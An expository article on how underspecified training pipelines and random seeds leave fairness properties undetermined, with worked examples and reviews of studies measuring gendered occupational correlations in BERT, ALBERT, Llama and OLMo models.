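# Underspecification in machine learning pipelines and what it means for fairness evaluation

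## How training can leave a model's behaviour undetermined

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on ordinary test data. These models may still behave differently elsewhere, for example on blurred photographs, patients at another hospital, or kinds of applicants that the test data hardly contain. The underlying observation is older than the term. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that quite different models often reach similar error rates on the same data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting but equally plausible accounts of one event. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) documented underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging,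 language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

Some of the differences concern fairness. Two lending models may be equally accurate, yet one may refuse creditworthy minority applicants far more often than the other. A fairness score from a single model may therefore reflect the training procedure or only chance in one run. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to improve the score and to a regulator or auditor who has to rely on it.

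### Pipelines, held-out accuracy and seeds

A model here is a function that takes a description of a case, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan form, and returns a prediction. The prediction depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which range from two in a toy example to billions in a large language model. Training sets the weights. The usual method, gradient descent, starts with some initial weights, measures how far the predictions are from the known answers, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until the error stops falling.

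Training is one stage of a training pipeline, which D'Amour and colleagues define as "the full procedure followed to train and validate a predictor". The pipeline also includes preparing the data, choosing the model type and running the checks a model must pass to be accepted. Nearly all pipelines check held-out accuracy. The developer sets aside a random part of the data before training, then measures how often the trained model is right on it. This detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a coincidence in the data, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples and have the same gaps and coincidences.

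Training usually involves several random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Software makes these choices with a random number generator. The random seed is the number that starts the generator, and nobody can predict how changing it will affect the model. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models, sorts developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, and gives the seed as an example of an arbitrary choice.

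Starting weights and data order can each cause variation between training runs on their own. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss, the measure of error that training minimises, was 0.0076 when only the starting weights differed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data differed, and 0.0082 when both differed. With so few runs, the three figures are hardly distinguishable. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights produces the full run-to-run variation, though the result depended on the length of training. Changing the seed is thus a convenient way to apply a small disturbance, and a change of hardware can have a similar effect.

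### Two features that always agree

A model with two weights can show how a pipeline can leave behaviour undetermined. Suppose a company trains a screening model on its past applicants, using two features and a label that are each 0 or 1. The feature x1 is 1 if the applicant has the required experience. The feature x2 is 1 if the application contains a cue that suggests the applicant is male, such as membership of a men's sports club. The label y is 1 if the applicant went on to do well. By chance, x1 and x2 are equal in every record, and y equals both. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2.

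When x1 = x2 = 1, the prediction is w1 + w2 and the correct answer is 1. When x1 = x2 = 0, the prediction is 0 whatever the weights are, which is correct. So every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 fits the data perfectly. These infinitely many pairs form a straight line in the plane of possible weights.

The starting weights determine which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. If the weights start at (0.6, 0), the prediction for an experienced applicant is 0.6, which is 0.4 too low. Because x1 and x2 are equal, changing either weight has the same effect on the prediction, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount, for example to (0.7, 0.1), then (0.75, 0.15), then (0.775, 0.175). The difference between the weights stays at 0.6, and they stop changing when their sum reaches 1, at (0.8, 0.2). Starting at (0, 0.6) leads by the same steps to (0.2, 0.8).

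Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, prove the general rule for linear models of this kind. When many settings of the weights fit perfectly and gradient descent reaches one of them, it reaches the one closest to the starting weights in ordinary straight-line distance. The size of the steps makes no difference to the destination, and neither does the choice of examples used at each step. (Neural networks are not linear, and there the order of the data does matter, as the language-model runs above indicate.)

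Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish the two trained models. The held-out records come from the same pool of applicants, x1 and x2 agree in them too, and both models classify every record correctly. The models differ when an experienced woman applies and her form lacks the male cue (x1 = 1, x2 = 0). The model with weights (0.8, 0.2) gives her a score of 0.8, while the model with weights (0.2, 0.8) gives her 0.2. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, she gets an interview under the first model and a rejection under the second, only because training started from different initial weights.

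Fixing the starting point would make the outcome repeatable but not justified. Training that starts at (0, 0) always ends at (0.5, 0.5), a model that puts half its weight on the gender cue, though nothing in the data favours a half over a fifth or zero. Adding one past applicant who had experience, lacked the cue and had a good record would force w1 = 1 and therefore w2 = 0. A developer's rule that the gender cue gets no weight would give the same result. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification in these terms, as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

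### The set of good models

Real models rarely tie exactly, so a formal definition needs a tolerance. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and let L(f) be the error of model f. Let f* be the model in F with the lowest error. For a tolerance ε, the set of good models, or Rashomon set, is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the best model errs on 10% of cases and the tolerance ε is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 11%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to 3% of accuracy as the typical tolerance. It adds that ordinary development work routinely produces near-optimal models, through changes of seed, sweeps over training settings and restrictions on the features, even when nobody thinks of it as computing a Rashomon set.

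Definitions differ in ways that affect the size of the set. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, allow models to be compared with one already in use, such as a bank's existing credit score, instead of the best model in the class. They can also set the tolerance as a proportion, so that a benchmark error of 10% and a proportional tolerance of 1% give a limit of 10.1%, not 11%. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) spells out a further distinction between the set computed from the data at hand and the "true" set, computed from each model's error on the whole population. Only the first can be inspected, and a model can enter it by chance.

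In the hiring example with zero tolerance, the set of good models is the whole line w1 + w2 = 1. It includes the pair (5, −4), which fits every past record and would give the new applicant a score of 5. No sensible pipeline would return that model, because training would have to start with weights that differ by 9. The set of good models depends on a model class and a dataset, whereas underspecification is a property of a pipeline and concerns the models it can return. Retraining with new seeds samples those models. They can vary much less than the full set does, and some may miss the tolerance and so fall outside the set.

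Ganesh and colleagues build a general definition of multiplicity on the same idea. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they differ by no more than a stated threshold on every performance measure used to decide whether a model is acceptable, but by more than a stated threshold on some other measure. If the other measure is the prediction for each person, this is called predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. If it is a measure of fairness, this is called fairness multiplicity, which researchers have studied much less. Only about 24% of the papers in the review deal with any form of multiplicity other than conflicting predictions and explanations.

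### When the best-scoring model is the problem

A model with good test scores may rely on gender even without underspecification. Suppose instead that past managers in the hiring example rated employees by gender, so that the label y equals x2 in every record, while x1 agrees with y only nine times in ten. Some records then show experience, no male cue and a bad rating, and fitting these perfectly requires w1 to be 0. Fitting the records with both features and a good rating then requires w2 to be 1. Gradient descent reaches this pair of weights, (0, 1), from any starting point because no other pair fits the data perfectly.

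D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Because the spurious cue helps prediction in this data, a model must depend on it more to score better on held-out records. In the original version of the example, a model that ignores gender scores just as well as one that uses it, and the pipeline could have returned the model that ignores it.

Structural failure and underspecification need different remedies. Under structural failure, every seed produces the same bad model, so retraining and choosing among the results does not help. The developer has to change the data, the label or the objective, and should expect measured accuracy to fall. Under underspecification, a better model exists with the same held-out accuracy, but the developer needs another test to identify it. Agreement among seeds is not evidence of fairness, because seeds also agree when they all produce the same biased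 model. Most real cases probably mix the two, with a cue that helps accuracy a little and models that depend on it to different degrees.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Models with the same overall accuracy can differ in fairness by relying on different cues, such as gender, or by distributing their errors differently across groups. For example, in a test set of 1,000 people, with 800 from a majority group and 200 from a minority group, any model that makes 100 errors is 90% accurate, however those errors are divided between the groups.

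| Errors among 800 majority members | Errors among 200 minority members | Majority error rate | Minority error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 60 | 40 | 7.5% | 20% | 12.5 points |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 100 | 0 | 12.5% | 0% | −12.5 points |

The models with the 80/20 and 60/40 splits have identical overall accuracy, but the first treats the groups alike by this measure, while the second is wrong about one in five minority members. Because the majority is four times as large, lowering its error rate by one percentage point allows the minority's to rise by four without changing overall accuracy. A smaller minority has less effect on overall accuracy, so a given accuracy permits a wider range of gaps between the groups. The last two rows show the arithmetic limits. Whether real pipelines produce models near those limits has to be tested empirically.

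A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a stated rate. The table uses the gap in error rates, which is the gap in accuracy with the sign reversed. Three other gaps are common. The gap in selection rates is the difference in how often each group gets a given decision, such as a loan approval, whether or not the decision was right. Statistical parity requires this gap to be zero. The gap in false positive rates is the difference between groups in how often the model flags people who do not have the outcome in question, such as defendants who did not reoffend. The gap in false negative rates is the difference between groups in how often the model misses people who do have the outcome, such as patients with a disease.

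Coston and colleagues express gaps between two groups as the average prediction for one group minus the average for the other. Statistical parity uses the averages over everyone in each group, while other measures use only people with a given true outcome. The same formula covers models that return a risk score instead of a yes or no. When the output is yes or no, the average prediction among people without the outcome is the false positive rate.

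A model can have no gap between groups in one rate and still have a gap in another. Suppose that half of each group has the outcome in the example of the model with the 80/20 split. If all 80 majority errors are missed cases, the majority's false positive rate is 0%. If all 20 minority errors are false alarms, the false positive rate among the 100 minority members without the outcome is 20%. The gap in error rates is still zero. Retraining may therefore leave one gap steady and move another, so anyone claiming that a pipeline is underspecified with respect to fairness has to specify which rate they mean.

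### Stress tests

To tell apart models with the same held-out accuracy, an evaluation must measure something else. D'Amour and colleagues call such an evaluation a stress test and distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive versions.

A stratified test divides the ordinary test data into groups by some attribute and scores each group separately. The table of majority and minority errors shows the results of one such test. This kind of test needs no new examples, only a record of who belongs to which group, but some groups can be small, which makes their scores noisy.

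A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The tester may alter existing examples, for instance by blurring photographs, or collect new ones from another camera, hospital or population. In the hiring example, a shifted test would use applicants in whom experience and the male cue no longer go together. With the interview cut-off at 0.5, the model with weights (0.8, 0.2) would classify them all by experience, while its twin would classify them by gender.

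A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and records how the output changes. For example, deleting the male cue from an experienced applicant's input lowers the score from 1 to 0.8 under the weights (0.8, 0.2), and from 1 to 0.2 under the weights (0.2, 0.8). The drop equals the weight on gender. The test doesn't need true labels, so it is practical where outcomes are unknown or disputed, but the edited input must still make sense. Swapping "he" for "she" in a sentence is easy, whereas changing a person's sex in a medical record while holding everything else fixed may produce a record of a patient who could not exist.

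All three kinds of test check only behaviours that somebody thought of beforehand. A pipeline that passes a test for gender may still leave the model's behaviour towards older applicants undetermined. For this reason, D'Amour and Heller say that most of the work lies outside the algorithm, in understanding how people will use the model and where its training data came from.

### Retraining as an experiment

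Testing one trained model, however thoroughly, does not show what other models the pipeline might have returned. In the protocol of D'Amour and colleagues, the experimenter runs the same pipeline many times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the seed. The experimenter then checks that the resulting models have practically the same held-out accuracy. If they do not, the pipeline's own acceptance test is enough to choose between them, and the developer could simply take the most accurate one. If they do, the experimenter applies the stress tests to every model and examines three properties of the results.

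Three properties of the spread in stress-test performance across models matter. The first is its size relative to the spread in held-out accuracy. The second is whether held-out accuracy predicts stress-test performance. If it did, ordinary model selection would find the models that do well under stress, but it cannot when the correlation is weak. Performance on one stress test may also be a poor guide to performance on another. The third property is whether the differences between models are systematic. Models that differ in a consistent way across related tests have probably learned different solutions, while differences without a pattern look more like noise.

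In the study of image classifiers, the researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested each copy on the ordinary test photographs and on ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs with artificial damage such as pixelation, motion blur or altered contrast. In the 2020 preprint, the standard deviation in accuracy across the fifty models is 0.1 percentage points on clean images and 2.4 on pixelated ones. This is a factor of 24, or a little over one order of magnitude, although D'Amour and Heller write in their summary for a general audience that some tests varied by "orders of magnitude more" than the standard one. Performance on one kind of damage was also a poor predictor of performance on another.

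The researchers found a similar pattern in a larger network, already trained on some 300 million images, when they varied the seed only in the final, much shorter stage of training. For language models, the evidence on size is more mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next word. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. Frequent words and function words such as "the" converged more reliably than rare words and content words. Because this comparison measures general agreement and is not a stress test, it leaves open how far two large models may differ on a specific matter such as the link between an occupation and a gender.

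### How much of the spread is noise

Some scatter between retrained models would appear even if all of them were equally good. A test set is a finite sample. Two models with the same true accuracy will fail on somewhat different images, and their scores on any particular sample will differ by chance. Jordan separates this scatter from genuine differences with an identity. For a test set of n examples, the expected variance of the measured error across seeds is

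(1 − 1/n) × (variance of the true error) + (1/n) × (average variance on a single example).

The second term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the test set grows. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Measured accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points across runs, but he estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points. When he split the test images into two halves, the quarter of seeds that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. Keeping the best-scoring of many seeds therefore gains a developer almost nothing on ordinary data, which supports the protocol's premise that such models perform equally well.

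Changing the seed produces real differences in accuracy on shifted data. Jordan trained 1,000 smaller ResNets on ImageNet and removed the sampling noise from the results. The standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same kinds of object. This confirms the direction of D'Amour and colleagues' finding with twenty times as many models, but the effect is about a tenth of what they measured on pixelated photographs. The size of the effect evidently depends on the stress test, and Jordan does not explain why the differences are larger on shifted data.

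The same reasoning shows that sampling noise cannot explain the pixelation result. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images. If the models' errors on different images were independent, the noise would have a standard deviation of at most the square root of 1/(4 × 50,000), or about 0.0022. The observed 0.024 is more than ten times that. The 0.001 on clean images is small enough to be mostly noise.

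Fairness gaps are seldom measured on samples of that size. For yes-or-no predictions, Jordan derives a noise variance of roughly the error rate divided by 2n, assuming that the share of seeds that produce a "yes" for a case matches how often "yes" is correct. With a 10% error rate in both groups in the table above, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points for the 200 minority members and 0.8 for the 800 majority members. If the groups' errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is about 1.8 points. A change in the gap from 0 to 12.5 points between two runs is far larger than this noise would explain, but a change of two or three points may not reflect any real difference between the models.

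The same caution applies to claims that one method beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, if two seeds of the same model can differ by a statistically significant amount, a significant difference between two single models does not show that one design is superior. The paper proposes adding seed variation to the statistical test as a separate source of uncertainty, so that a claim of improvement needs more evidence.

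## One hundred BERT models and the link between gender and occupation

The link between occupations and gender offers a way to study the same problem in language models. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) developed several ways to measure this link. They use the term "gendered correlations" instead of "bias" because they consider bias and fairness subjective and variable between cultures. A gendered correlation is only a measured link between a model's outputs and the gender associated with a word.

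The experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and ALBERT, a more compact variant. Developers train such models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in words that the developer has hidden in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller labelled dataset for one task, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Each stage has its own random seed. BERT's successors are far larger, write whole documents and usually take instructions in ordinary language, without fine-tuning for each task. But BERT needs little enough computing power that researchers can train it many times with different seeds.

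### Turning a correlation into a number

In the sentence-similarity test, a fine-tuned model rates how close two sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. Webster and colleagues took test sentences that begin with "A man" or "A woman" and made copies that replace the subject with an occupation. Suppose a model rates "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" at 3.1, and "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking" at 3.4. Subtracting the man's score from the woman's gives 3.1 − 3.4 = −0.3, so the model rates the doctor sentence as closer in meaning to the one about a man. If the model did not associate doctors with either gender, the difference would be zero on average.

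The researchers repeat this for many sentences and occupations. They then correlate the differences with the percentage of women in each occupation, as recorded by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In an invented example, the average differences are −0.6 for carpenters, −0.3 for doctors and +0.6 for nurses, and women hold 10%, 40% and 90% of these jobs. The correlation is 0.99, which is close to the maximum of 1 and higher than in real models.

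The pronoun test uses Winogender, a dataset of sentences that mention two people and contain one pronoun, such as "The doctor told the patient that she would write a prescription". The meaning of the sentence determines who "she" is. The researchers record how likely the model is to link "she" to the occupation, and again correlate this likelihood with the share of women in that occupation.

A correlation measures how closely the model's leanings follow the labour market, not how large they are. Dividing the three invented differences by 100 would leave the correlation at 0.99, although differences that small would hardly ever change a decision. Shifting every occupation towards men by the same amount would also leave the correlation unchanged. Webster and colleagues had a related problem with another test, in which a model reads a biography and names the person's profession. The correlation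 was about 0.7 and hardly differed between models, so they reported the slope of the fitted line instead.

### Equal accuracy with different correlations

ALBERT Base and ALBERT Large both scored 0.92 on ordinary pronoun resolution. On Winogender, their gendered correlations were 0.28 and 0.50.

This comparison does not isolate chance, because ALBERT Base has 12 million weights and ALBERT Large has 18 million. The researchers also had only one pretrained copy of each. They repeated the task training five times, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.03, so chance at that stage is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.22. Model size or chance in pretraining could still explain it. Webster and colleagues found no systematic trend with size among four BERT models with 29 million to 334 million weights. From the smallest model to the largest, the pronoun correlations were 0.28, 0.28, 0.43 and 0.37.

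The large gap between the two ALBERT models appeared in only one of the three tasks, so ALBERT Large is not more gendered in general. On the similarity test both models had a correlation of 0.64, and in the biographies test their slopes were 0.38 and 0.37.

### One pipeline, a hundred models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues, including Webster, compared models of the same size. They pretrained the large version of BERT five times on the same text, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times for sentence similarity and 20 times for pronoun resolution, again changing only the seed. This produced 100 models for each task.

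| | Sentence similarity | Pronoun resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test data | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.960 to 0.965 |
| Correlation with US employment statistics | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Rank correlation between accuracy and gendered correlation | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| F statistic for accuracy | 5.66 | 48.98 |
| F statistic for gendered correlation | 9.66 | 7.91 |

For sentence similarity, accuracy means the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings. On both tasks, accuracy varied little while the gendered correlation varied widely. On the pronoun task, the gendered correlation had a range of 0.25, slightly wider than the gap between the two ALBERT models.

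The range across a hundred runs, however, is wider than the difference a developer would usually see between two of them. If the correlations followed a bell curve, a range of 0.25 among 100 models would imply a standard deviation of about 0.05, and two models picked at random would typically differ by about 0.06. The same rough calculation gives a typical difference of 0.09 for sentence similarity. So a gap as large as ALBERT's is possible between two runs of one pipeline, but unusual.

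The F statistic indicates how much the pretraining seed matters. It is the ratio of the variance between pretrainings to the variance within them. To compute it, take the average result for the 20 models from each pretraining, find the variance of the five averages, multiply it by 20, and divide by the average variance among models that share a pretraining. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the averages would still scatter a little by chance, and F would be about 1. (The caption of the paper's table gives the ratio the other way round, which would turn a high value into evidence against an effect. The main text has it right.)

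F values of 9.66 and 7.91 are far too high for chance with groups of this size, so the pretraining seed does affect gendered correlation. However, its share of the variance is smaller than those values might suggest. A standard estimate of the ratio of pretraining variance to fine-tuning variance is (F − 1)/20, which gives 0.43 for sentence similarity and 0.35 for pronouns. By that estimate, the pretraining seed accounts for about 30% of the variance in gendered correlation on the similarity task and 26% on the pronoun task, and fine-tuning accounts for the rest. Five pretrainings are too few to estimate these shares precisely. Still, a developer who downloads a single pretrained model and fine-tunes it repeatedly will miss part of the variation. The standard deviations that Webster and colleagues reported have the same limitation.

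The pretraining seed also affected accuracy, most strongly on pronouns, though only within a range of half a percentage point. Accuracy and gendered correlation were only weakly related, so a seed that produced higher accuracy did not reliably produce a stronger or weaker gendered correlation.

To find out whether models differed systematically, D'Amour and colleagues applied principal-component analysis to the similarity ratings of 20 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The leading pattern, the one that explains the most variation between models, accounted for 22%. Twenty models allow at most 19 patterns, so each would account for about 5% if the differences were random. At its extremes, the leading pattern separated models by gender stereotype. Models at one end gave low similarity to pairs such as "man" and "nurse" or "woman" and "carpenter", while models at the other end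 did not. Gender was therefore a prominent part of how these 20 models differed, though other patterns accounted for most of the variation.

### StereoSet across five seeds

The similarity and pronoun tests both need fine-tuning. StereoSet, a benchmark for pretrained models, does not. It presents a context with three possible continuations: one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one makes no sense. The items cover gender, profession, race and religion. A language score records how often the model prefers a sensible continuation to the senseless one, and a stereotype score records how often it prefers the stereotyped continuation to its opposite. The ideal values are 100 and 50. The benchmark combines them as

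combined score = language score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50,

where s is the stereotype score. With a language score of 85 and a stereotype score of 60, the combined score is 85 × 40/50 = 68. If the stereotype score rises to 62, the combined score falls to 64.6.

The combined score had a range of 3.35 points across D'Amour and colleagues' five pretraining runs. The top six models on the benchmark's public leaderboard had a narrower range, even though they differed in size, design and training data. In the example above, a two-point change in the stereotype score is enough to produce a range as wide as 3.35 points.

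Some of this range may be sampling noise. If every choice between stereotype and counter-stereotype on a 4,000-question test were a coin toss, the stereotype score would have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The combined score would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and five models would typically span about 3 points. This is an upper limit, since copies of the same model agree on many questions, but it makes the range alone weak evidence of real differences in stereotyping. Either way, a leaderboard gap smaller than this range does not establish that one design is less stereotyped than another.

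### Whether accuracy requires stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues infer from the weak relation between accuracy and gendered correlation that an accurate model does not have to learn strong gendered correlations. The rank correlations, 0.21 and 0.08, are weak evidence for this because the models were all nearly equal in accuracy, which makes it hard to see how accuracy relates to anything else. With 100 models, the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction, so the similarity result is compatible with anything from no relation to a moderate one. The true margin is wider because the models come in clusters of 20 that share a pretraining run.

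Models with low correlations provide better support. If a model with a gendered correlation of 0.3 rates sentences about as well as one with 0.7, the stronger link was not necessary for the task. This holds whether or not there is a trend across the hundred models.

Every model acquired some gendered correlation, with lowest values of 0.3 on similarity and 0.26 on pronouns, and the seed determined how much more it acquired. The pipeline therefore appears to combine underspecification with something closer to a structural failure. Because reseeding never produced a model without the shared part of the correlation, it cannot show whether that part helps accuracy, but changing the pretraining data can. When Webster and colleagues added copies of the text with the genders swapped, the similarity correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.06 on average, though it varied considerably between restarts, and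 accuracy stayed at 0.89.

Sentence similarity is a favourable case because the walker's gender does not affect the meaning of "a doctor is walking". When gender helps predict the answer, using it may improve a model's accuracy. The biographies are closer to this second case, because some professions in the data are mostly one gender. The slope for the biographies was between 0.29 and 0.38 for every BERT and ALBERT model tested, and the gender-swapped text did not reduce it.

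Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) provide some further evidence from newer models in *Bias after Prompting*. They tested Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, on WinoBias, a set of pronoun sentences similar to Winogender. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model picked it when the pronoun was male than when it was female, then averaged the absolute differences. When asked directly, the version with 70 billion weights resolved 98.0% of the unambiguous sentences correctly and had an average bias of 9.9 points. The version with 8 billion weights resolved 94.9% correctly and had an average bias of 27.8 points.

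On unambiguous sentences, better accuracy reduces this bias almost automatically, since a model that is always right picks the same person whatever the pronoun. The ambiguous sentences are more informative because they have no right answer. On those, the larger model's bias was 17.1 points and the smaller model's was 48.7, so high accuracy evidently does not require a bias as large as the smaller model's. But because the two models differ in size, the comparison cannot show what retraining either one would do. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) likewise found that smaller versions generally predicted gender with more confidence, which suggests they rely more on stereotypes.

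### What the benchmarks measure

Other researchers have disputed the validity of the tests behind all these results. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four benchmarks built from pairs of contrasting sentences, including StereoSet, WinoBias and Winogender. They found that the benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they measure, and that many items rest on ambiguous or unstated assumptions about what counts as a stereotype. A model may prefer one sentence of a pair for reasons unrelated to any social group, such as more natural wording.

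*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that StereoSet covers its categories unevenly, so a model that improves in a heavily sampled category can look fairer on the combined score while remaining biased about religion or gender. Opposite errors can also cancel out, since a model that always chose the stereotype in half the items and always rejected it in the other half would get the ideal stereotype score of 50.

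The wording of a test also affects its results. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that language models produced significantly different pronouns when a prompt drew attention to gender or was phrased as an instruction. Measures based on generated text often exaggerated bias compared with measures based on next-word probabilities. Two laboratories could therefore report different levels of bias for the same model without either making a mistake.

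These objections weaken any reading of a gendered correlation as a measure of harm, but they weaken the claim that the seed changes a model's behaviour much less. All the BERT models for a task were tested on the same items, so a badly written item was equally bad for each of them. Random scatter would not have produced the clustering by pretraining. A model with a correlation of 0.3 therefore behaves differently from one with 0.7, at least on sentences of this kind. Whether the difference would affect anything a user would notice remains to be shown.

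### Whether the tests predict what current models write

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes template tests as still the dominant method for measuring gender bias in language models, even though much recent work has moved to longer texts. *ProText* (2026) argues that templates, sentence completions and multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to models used mainly to generate text. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) adds that fixed answer options cannot capture the complexity of real conversations.

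In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues, including D'Amour, (2024) tested this directly on three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The short tests were WinoBias questions and a completion test that measured how likely a male or female word was to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". For the realistic tests, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for learners of English, each about a person in one of 40 occupations. The researchers counted pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

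They applied three measures to both kinds of test. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women. Skew is the average lean towards men, so opposite leanings cancel out. The stereotype measure is how much more often results match the occupation's stereotype than contradict it.

Of the three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion weights was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests. Applying the three measures to three writing tasks gave nine realistic comparisons, and it was the least biased in only two of them. A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. Results also differed between writing tasks, so a model that did well in bedtime stories did not necessarily do well in language exercises. In the final version of the paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) report no significant correlation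 between the standard measures and those based on longer texts.

Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the mismatch. Each Llama model generated 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, so the skew measure, averaged over occupations, has a standard deviation of at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. But there are only nine comparisons among three models, and each model comes from a single training run. If these models vary with the random seed roughly as much as BERT does, another run might have changed the ranking on the short tests.

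Sivakumar and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They measured each model's gender leaning for 40 occupations twice, once from the probabilities it assigned to the next word and once from its answers to multiple-choice questions. The two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. Earlier studies had mostly found weak relations between such measurements. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same metric and the same WinoBias sentences for both, and they attribute the earlier results partly to the use of different metrics.

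The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model and found that if the model links nurses with women in one format, it does so in another. Lum and colleagues compared models across different tasks and found that the model with the weakest links in a short test does not necessarily have the weakest links in a story. Someone choosing between retrained copies of a model needs the comparison between models, for which the evidence is poor.

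Recent work on OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows another way a correlation with employment statistics can mislead. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the version with 7 billion weights write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. They did this at four points in training: after pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. A second language model classified each character's gender. It was correct for 90.5% of the narratives whose prompts had stated the gender.

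The odds of a female character rose to 2.31 times those of the pretrained model after the first of these stages, then to 2.77 and 3.14 times. Odds 3.14 times as high raise the share of women in an occupation from 50% to about 76%, or from 10% to about 26%. After the later training, women made up a larger share of the model's characters than of US workers in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

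The order of the occupations nevertheless followed gender stereotypes. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. A general shift towards women does not change this order, so a correlation with employment statistics could stay almost the same while the share of women in the stories changed greatly. The fine-tuning data do not obviously explain the shift. Female words outnumber male ones by only 7.7%, and mentions of the selected occupations are mostly associated with men.

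Gadhia and colleagues tested one released model for each stage. The 95% interval for the increase in odds runs from 1.72 to 3.11 after the first stage and from 2.14 to 4.62 after the last, so they overlap considerably. The intervals reflect variation between the prompts and narratives, but not between training runs. Rerunning the same stages with a new seed could produce increases of a different size, or in a different order.

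## Telling a real change in bias from a lucky seed

Developers who find a strong gendered correlation in a model can change the training text or settings and measure again. If the score falls, the change may have worked. But the new model often comes from a new training run, and results from the hundred BERT models show that a new run alone can change the score. Developers can't tell which caused the drop from one measurement before the change and one after.

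### Two ways to weaken a gendered correlation

One of the two interventions Webster and colleagues tried was counterfactual data augmentation, in which a program finds sentences containing a gendered word and adds a copy with the word's counterpart. For example, a sentence about a man who founded a church is joined by one about a woman who did. In the combined training data, the rest of the sentence appears equally often with either gender, but only for gendered words on the program's list. Training on the swapped copies alone shifted the correlations further, sometimes so far that the models linked occupations with the opposite gender.

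The other intervention, dropout, does not refer to gender. It sets a random fraction of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, so the model cannot rely heavily on any one of them. Developers normally use dropout to stop a model from memorising its training examples. Webster and colleagues reasoned that it might also weaken associations between words in a sentence. They raised BERT's dropout rate from the default 10% to 15% for the values that govern how words influence one another, and to 20% for the rest.

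| Model | Pronoun correlation | Pronoun accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Large, as released | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| BERT Large, augmentation | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| BERT Large, more dropout | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| ALBERT Large, as released | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| ALBERT Large, augmentation | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| ALBERT Large, more dropout | 0.21 | 0.91 |

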